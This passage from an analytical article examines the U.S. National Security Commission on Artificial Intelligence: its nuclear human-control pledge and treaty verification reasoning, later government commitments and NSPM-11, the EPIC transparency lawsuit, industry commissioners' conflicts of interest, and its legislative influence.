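The commission counted the lack of verification against a treaty on autonomous weapons but not against the nuclear pledge. The best defense of this difference is that keeping an agreement that a rival secretly broke would hurt the United States much more in the case of autonomous weapons. If the United States gave up these weapons and China secretly kept them, American forces might lose battles. If Russia broke a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch, the danger would be grave, but the American promise would not have caused it or weakened the United States, which had no plans to automate launches.

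The Biological Weapons Convention is also a precedent for agreements without inspection. Horowitz said that it has no verification regime but helped establish a strong norm, though he acknowledged that the lack of verification may have made violations more likely. Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research told the same panel that good verification methods were years away and that governments should not wait for them before reducing risks.

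This defense works, but it makes verification less important than the commission did. The more important difference is that the United States wanted autonomous weapons but not automated nuclear launches. By the same reasoning, it could safely make unverifiable promises not to use any autonomous weapon it didn't want to use, perhaps including drones that search cities for individual people, but the commission proposed no such promise.

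The commission was also inconsistent about trust. It expected Russian and Chinese commitments on autonomous weapons to be "empty ones", yet it meant the nuclear pledge to give countries confidence in each other. If Russia's commitments are empty, a pledge from Russia should not raise anyone's estimate of *p*. The pledge could still put pressure on governments that refuse to make it, and the commission openly planned to use it that way.

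### Slowing down a crisis

A promise to leave the launch decision to humans does little to stop a war from escalating to that decision. The arms control experts who met commission representatives in November 2020 warned, according to Klare, that if both sides relied on AI-enabled command systems, fighting could move faster than people could understand it and lead to early, unintended use of nuclear weapons.

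The commission recommended talks with Russia and China. The United States and Russia could add the effects of AI to their existing Strategic Security Dialogue. China had resisted a similar dialogue for nearly a decade, but its experts had recently joined several unofficial discussions about the safety of military AI, which the commission took as a sign of interest. The commission wanted the governments to discuss their military doctrines, the need for rigorous testing, and where each saw a risk that a conventional conflict would escalate.

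Such talks could lead to an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It would set operating rules for autonomous military systems. For instance, it might specify how close an uncrewed boat may come to a foreign warship, so that a routine maneuver is not mistaken for an attack.

The countries could also agree on "automated escalation tripwires", as the arms control experts had proposed. With one installed, an air defense system might shoot down incoming missiles by itself but need an officer's approval to fire at the base that launched them. A tripwire would require human approval only where a mistake could widen the war, a sensible compromise between full automation and approval of every step. But neither side could easily check that the other had installed one, and a commander who feared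 losing a fast exchange would be tempted to turn it off.

The commission also considered sharing safety technology with rivals. In the 1970s the United States gave the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. The commission was unsure whether AI had an equivalent that would make accidents less likely without making weapons much more effective.

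### What governments promised

The United States made the pledge within two years. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) describes a 2022 working paper in which France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement" for all critical actions in decisions about nuclear use. The Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the document the commission had named, contained a similar commitment to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use.

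The word "informing" makes this broader than the commission's recommendation, because it also covers the information the president relies on. It is hard to say how much broader. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found that states still lacked a shared understanding of "human in the loop" and "human control".

China followed in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commission had hoped for such a statement from China, whose representatives had been reluctant a few years earlier, but the statement included no means of verification. The Future of Life Institute (2025) cautioned that it was unclear whether governments' recognition of the risk would grow or fade as new leaders took office.

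A UN vote the next year showed the limits of the agreement. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine opponents. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

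Countries could vote this way and still oppose letting machines launch nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers have been much more willing to state the principle of human control themselves than to let other countries demand it of them. The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), took note of the Chinese-American statement and of similar policies in Britain and France. But it covered whole command systems and urged nuclear states to publish policies explaining how they would keep humans in control. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported that the United States had objected to a companion resolution on military AI as a step toward "a global governance regime".

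### NSPM-11 and American law

The Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) had also applied the principle to agencies, prohibiting them from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing presidential decisions on nuclear use. Agencies could not obtain waivers for prohibited uses, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*.

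President Trump removed this prohibition on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 and its "associated guidance". The Biden administration had issued the framework under that earlier memorandum. The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticized the loss of the framework.

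Still, NSPM-11 does not authorize automated launches. It requires military AI to be controllable and to comply with the law, and it defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which arguably implies that people make the decisions. It also ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, and either could contain a limit on automated launches. But an implied or secret limit does not reassure a rival, and the commission's recommendation was mainly meant to provide that reassurance.

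Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025 predates the memorandum and doesn't depend on it. It states that the use of AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. Congress enacted it under the title "Sense of Congress", according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy. Its wording is closer to a statement of principle than to a prohibition, and it contains less than the 2024 framework did about the information that reaches the president.

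Congress may pass a stronger law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense act, finished five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The Arms Control Association noted that the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so the draft, much like the commission's pledge, doesn't cover targeting.

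Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argued in CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Congress should set the limits on AI in national security. Another president withdrew the 2024 framework after less than 20 months, which supports his argument. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' bills in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version but the Senate's had passed only in committee.

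## Secrecy, industry members and influence

The commission held its early meetings in private, and executives from four technology companies sat on it while it urged the government to spend far more on AI. Critics objected to both, and one sued over the secrecy.

### The EPIC lawsuit

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a Washington group that works on privacy and civil liberties. According to EPIC, the full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020 without announcing the meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, or opening them to the public. It also received more than 100 briefings in its first year. On 11 September 2019, EPIC asked the commission for its records and access to its meetings. It received neither and sued on 27 September.

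The case involved two laws, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972. FOIA lets anyone request existing records from a federal agency, which must release them unless an exemption applies, such as the one for classified information. FACA requires groups that advise the executive branch to announce their meetings, open them to the public and make their papers available without waiting for a request. Levine (2020), in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, describes FACA's requirements as "forward-looking". EPIC needed FOIA to learn about the commission's past work and FACA to follow the rest.

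The government first argued that FOIA did not apply because the commission was not an "agency". Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument on 3 December 2019 because Congress had made the commission an "establishment in the executive branch", one of the categories FOIA lists. The same defense act had exempted another new body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, so Congress evidently knew how to write an exemption. EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019) quotes the judge comparing the government to "a stranger offering candy to a child" for inviting him not to read the law literally. The commission began releasing records the next month.

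After losing its claim that the commission was not an agency, the government argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, and that the commission therefore did not have to meet in public. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument on 1 June 2020 in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*.

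McFadden's reasoning relied on two definitions of "agency" in federal law. The older one covers bodies with "substantial independent authority", such as the power to make binding decisions. In 1974 Congress adopted a wider definition for FOIA alone. The commission could investigate and recommend, but it could not bind anyone or compel testimony, so it was an agency only in the wider sense. The precedents the government cited showed, at most, that an agency in the older sense could not be an advisory committee. EPIC lost some of its claims by the same reasoning, because it had brought them under a law that uses the older definition.

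The government also argued that the two laws would conflict, since FOIA lets agencies withhold internal deliberations while FACA is meant to open up a committee's work. McFadden saw no conflict, because FACA adopts FOIA's exemptions. The government called it wasteful and absurd to make one body obey both laws, and he answered that prosecutors already cope with several overlapping disclosure rules.

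Finally, FACA excludes committees made up entirely of full-time or "permanent part-time" federal employees, and the government claimed that the commissioners were permanent part-timers. McFadden found that they were temporary, since the commission would close on a fixed date, and that they worked only intermittently around their day jobs. He cited an appeals court's warning that an agency could otherwise escape the law by briefly putting private citizens on its payroll. The commissioners had to meet in public partly because of their outside jobs, which gave many of them their expertise and some a potential conflict of interest.

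EPIC (2020) reported on 6 July that the commission would hold its first public plenary on 20 July. By then it had been holding plenaries for 16 months, and its final vote was seven months away. In *Joint Written Testimony* (2021), Schmidt, Work and colleagues told Congress that the commission had "operated in a transparent manner" for two years. This was generous, since the public could attend plenaries for less than a third of that time, and only because of a court order. However, the commission had published reports while its plenaries were closed and had asked for public comments in May 2020, before it lost the case.

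The commission produced some of its most successful advice while its meetings were still closed. It issued its first quarterly recommendations in March 2020, and Congress wrote several of them into the next defense act. Open meetings from the start might not have changed the result, but they would have given outsiders a chance to object before commissioners made up their minds.

The lawsuit ended in July 2021, when the two sides settled EPIC's claim for attorney's fees. EPIC (2021) says it forced the commission to disclose thousands of pages, though with many gaps. The commission blacked out the names of everyone involved in one email exchange about a footnote that sharply criticized the European Union's data protection law.

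### Commissioners with commercial interests

Horvitz of Microsoft, Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud held four of the commission's 15 seats. All four companies sell cloud computing to the government, and in December 2022 the Defense Department chose them to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. The commission had closed more than a year earlier and had no say in the award, but its advice concerned the same market. Work told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon needed a secure cloud and should "prioritize adoption of commercial AI solutions".

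The commission also proposed a national research infrastructure that would give universities and start-ups access to cloud computing. Schmidt argued that companies outside the top five should also have the resources to innovate. The plan could do this and still send a lot of public money to the largest cloud companies.

Horvitz's emails offer a small example of how commission work and company business could overlap. Horvitz's *NSCAI WG1 draft agenda for May 8* (2019) records that in August 2019 commission staff asked to visit Microsoft during a fact-finding trip to Seattle. They wanted to discuss the company's AI research and the place of ethics in it, and invited him to suggest other people to meet. On 6 September his office sent an agenda for a meeting in Redmond on 12 September.

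| Time | Session |
|---|---|
| 9:00–10:00 | Welcome and overview of AI research, by Horvitz |
| 10:00–10:40 | Azure AI, Microsoft's cloud AI platform |
| 10:45–11:15 | Best practices for scaling up AI, by Horvitz and others |
| 11:15–11:30 | Federal programs |

The released emails end that day, so they show what Microsoft planned but not what anyone said. Microsoft set aside more than a third of the time for a commercial product and for federal programs, which could mean sales to agencies, research partnerships or both. Ethics had no session of its own, although staff had asked about it and Horvitz had offered to cover it. He may have included it in his overview.

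The agenda shows that a commissioner's employer had an opportunity to present its product to people helping to write advice on government AI. It doesn't show that Horvitz sought the opportunity or that it changed any recommendation. Staff had proposed the visit, planned a similar trip to Boston, and logged more than 80 meetings with outside experts by July. Anyone studying how large organizations use AI would also want to visit Microsoft. The fair complaint is that access was unequal, because a small competitor or a critic of government AI had no commissioner to host a morning of presentations.

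Commissioners had to follow ethics rules as special government employees, outsiders who may work for the government for a limited time, generally 130 days a year. According to the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, such employees may not use staff time for personal purposes or public office for private gain. Horvitz and Moore also abstained from two chapters of the final report, but an abstention covers only the vote. Horvitz had already spent part of 2019 helping to rank research areas for government investment, and one of the two chapters dealt with research funding.

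Critics paid more attention to Schmidt. His ethics disclosure form ran to 38 pages, when such forms are usually a dozen at most, according to EPIC (2021). Its contents are not public. CNBC, quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without Disclosing Investments*, counted more than 50 investments in AI companies by Schmidt and entities connected to him while he was chairman. His spokesperson said he had followed all the rules, and people close to him said he had disclosed the investments to the government in a private filing.

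In December 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Eric Schmidt's investments and the lack of public disclosure made government advisory boards look like tools for "influence-peddling and profiteering". The Office of Senator Warren (2022) pointed to reports that companies he had invested in had won Pentagon contracts. The Tech Transparency Project raised a separate concern about a request for commission staff to help identify people for Schmidt to meet privately in China. None of these accounts establishes that he broke the law. Still, his disclosure form was confidential, so members of Congress who were weighing his advice on AI spending could not use it to judge how much he stood to gain.

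There is a good case for including industry members. Many of the people who know how to build and run large AI systems work for their companies, and Congress had given its own committees most of the nominations. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work said the business leaders on the commission were the most frustrated by the government's slow progress, because they knew large institutions could adopt AI.

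John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC, agreed that industry deserved a voice, but said in Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* that the commission needed more people from human rights groups and civil society to argue for "strong limitations on AI use". Mignon Clyburn was probably the closest it had to such a member. She was a former communications regulator who was at the time a fellow of the Open Society Foundations, and she worked with Horvitz on ethics.

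The final report partly supports Davisson's complaint. The commission recommended risk assessments for government AI, an independent auditor and a stronger privacy oversight board, all of which EPIC welcomed. But EPIC had also asked for "express, binding limits", and the commission left these to a future task force. Davisson said the commission was passing the job "down to the next advisory body". More civil society members could have forced a debate about specific limits, though the majority might still have voted against those limits.

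Others were much more enthusiastic, including Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, who called the final report "probably the most important commission report since the 9/11 Commission".

### Advice from AI risk groups

*Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) was joint advice to the commission from three organizations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. They sent it on 30 September 2020, while the commission was preparing its final report. The Future of Life Institute had also organized the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons that Horvitz signed.

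The table compares their main requests with the commission's final positions, as Schmidt and colleagues summarized them for Congress.

| Requested by the three groups | Commission's final position |
|---|---|
| AI staff on the National Security Council | A Technology Competitiveness Council led by the vice president |
| Human oversight of AI that controls highly destructive weapons, especially nuclear ones | A public commitment that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons |
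| Regular talks on AI safety with allies and rivals | Talks with rivals on crisis stability, and international standards for AI weapons |
| A presidential order on autonomous weapons, including a study of international limits and a possible ban | Reliance on existing Pentagon procedures, and opposition to a ban |
| More AI research on pandemics and climate change | Biosecurity as a top-tier priority, with climate change cited as a reason to broaden national security |
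| Particular attention to artificial general intelligence in government forecasts | No mention in the summary |

Nuclear weapons and crisis talks were the subjects on which the commission came closest to the groups' advice. This doesn't mean that the groups persuaded it, because arms control experts were asking for similar things and American policy already required a human decision to use nuclear weapons. The commission went further than the groups had asked on White House leadership, but its new council was meant to win a technology competition. The groups wanted staff who would also work on pandemics and other neglected risks.

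The commission and the groups also differed over how to balance speed and safety. The commission wrote in 2019 that technical hurdles must not become "excuses for inaction". The groups wanted the Pentagon to allow faster safety reviews only in rare circumstances, and to test for unlikely failures that could cause mass casualties or a major escalation. The commission also called for better testing, and the Key Considerations covered many of the same failures. But the commission wanted the military to be ready for AI by 2025, and such a deadline makes it harder to hold back a system that has passed most of its tests.

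The biggest omission was artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. The groups thought it might arrive "in coming years or decades" and asked intelligence agencies to take it seriously in their forecasts. Doing so would have taken very little effort. The commission's job was to look ahead on AI and national security, so it had good reason to give the subject a prominent place.

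### The contest with China

China was the commission's main reason for urgency. Schmidt and Work considered it the equal of the United States in many areas of AI and ahead in some applications, and they took seriously its ambition to lead the world within a decade. They also worried that a single plant 110 miles from China made the vast majority of the most advanced computer chips. They called the contest "a values competition", citing China's use of AI for surveillance and repression.

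They were willing to work with other countries on problems such as finding vaccines, but insisted that the United States "must win" the AI competition that was intensifying its rivalry with China. They quoted Henry Kissinger's remark that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and concluded that the country had to make large commitments before the technology's future was clear.

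The three AI risk groups agreed that the United States should invest and try to keep its lead. They objected to making great power competition the sole focus, because a government that fears falling behind may deploy systems too early, and a rival may see those systems as a threat and respond in kind. Because most analysts had failed to predict the collapse of the Soviet Union, the groups also wanted Washington to prepare for the possibility that relations with China would improve, and to review its AI guidance at least twice a year.

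Much of the commission's program would make sense on either view. New chip factories, better-trained engineers and a welcome for foreign scientists are useful even if relations with China improve. Commissioner Gilman Louie defended welcoming foreign scientists as an advantage that China could not match. The groups' warning applies mainly to faster military deployment, which is harder to justify on both views because it can worsen the rivalry it is meant to prepare for.

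The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) reported concerns that the commission's adversarial stance could make the world less stable, and that close ties between the military and private companies could create incentives for conflict. Fear of China helped justify budgets from which some commissioners' employers could profit, but commercial interest does not fully explain that fear, since members of Congress from both parties voiced it at the March 2021 hearing.

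EPIC attacked the claim about values, arguing that AI does not become democratic "just because it's built in America or by Americans" and may not respect the rule of law without clear guardrails. EPIC's lawsuit had also uncovered a report in the commission's files that described mass surveillance as "a killer application" for AI, even as it called the consequences of China's AI use "draconian". One document does not establish what commissioners believed, and the final report recommended many privacy protections. Still, EPIC's argument is a good one, and the contrast with China would have been more convincing if the commission had named some uses of AI that the American government should give up.

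### Laws and money

The commission influenced legislation unusually quickly. According to James Langevin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on technology, its first quarterly recommendations led to 13 provisions in the fiscal 2021 defense act, most of them about the AI workforce. Tara Rigler, a former commission spokesperson, told The Batch that lawmakers had incorporated 19 of its recommendations into the act. Both counts can be right, since one provision may carry out several recommendations and Langevin's count covers only the first quarter's recommendations. The Batch also wrote that the commission's recommendations were in over 190 laws in 2021 alone, which cannot be correct because Congress enacted fewer than 100 laws that year. The number may refer to individual provisions or proposals.

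The final report contained more than 100 recommendations, over 50 of them for the armed services committees. The commission made them easy to adopt by drafting the legislation itself, which Representative Stephen Lynch called "a head start". Rigler credited the commission with prompting the State Department to create a cyberspace bureau. The United States later made the nuclear pledge.

These successes might have happened without the commission. Schmidt and Work suggested spending perhaps $35 billion to revive American chip manufacturing, for example, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives. But chip companies and many lawmakers had also campaigned for the money. The commission probably had more influence over the narrow workforce provisions, where Congress worked directly from its proposals.

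The commission's largest request for research money was much less successful. Schmidt and colleagues asked Congress to double non-defense funding for AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. This implies a starting point of about $1 billion in 2021 and a cost of $62 billion over the next five years, more than half of it in the last year. The commission also wanted $8 billion a year for defense AI research by 2025. The two targets add up to the $40 billion that Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment".

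For comparison, the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university computer science, has a budget of about $9 billion a year for all fields. In May 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, endorsed the $32 billion figure in its roadmap for AI policy and urged Congress to reach it as soon as possible. The figure was thus still influential three years later, but spending had not reached it. The roadmap provided no money, and federal spending has almost certainly remained below the target since.

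As the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, continuing the commission's work privately. He still chaired the project in March 2023, according to U.S. Congress' *Eric Schmidt, SCSP Chair* (2023). Robert Work and Yll Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, joined him, and one of Schmidt's funds paid for it. EPIC called it "a privatized version of the AI Commission". As a private organization, the project does not have to open its meetings or records to the public.
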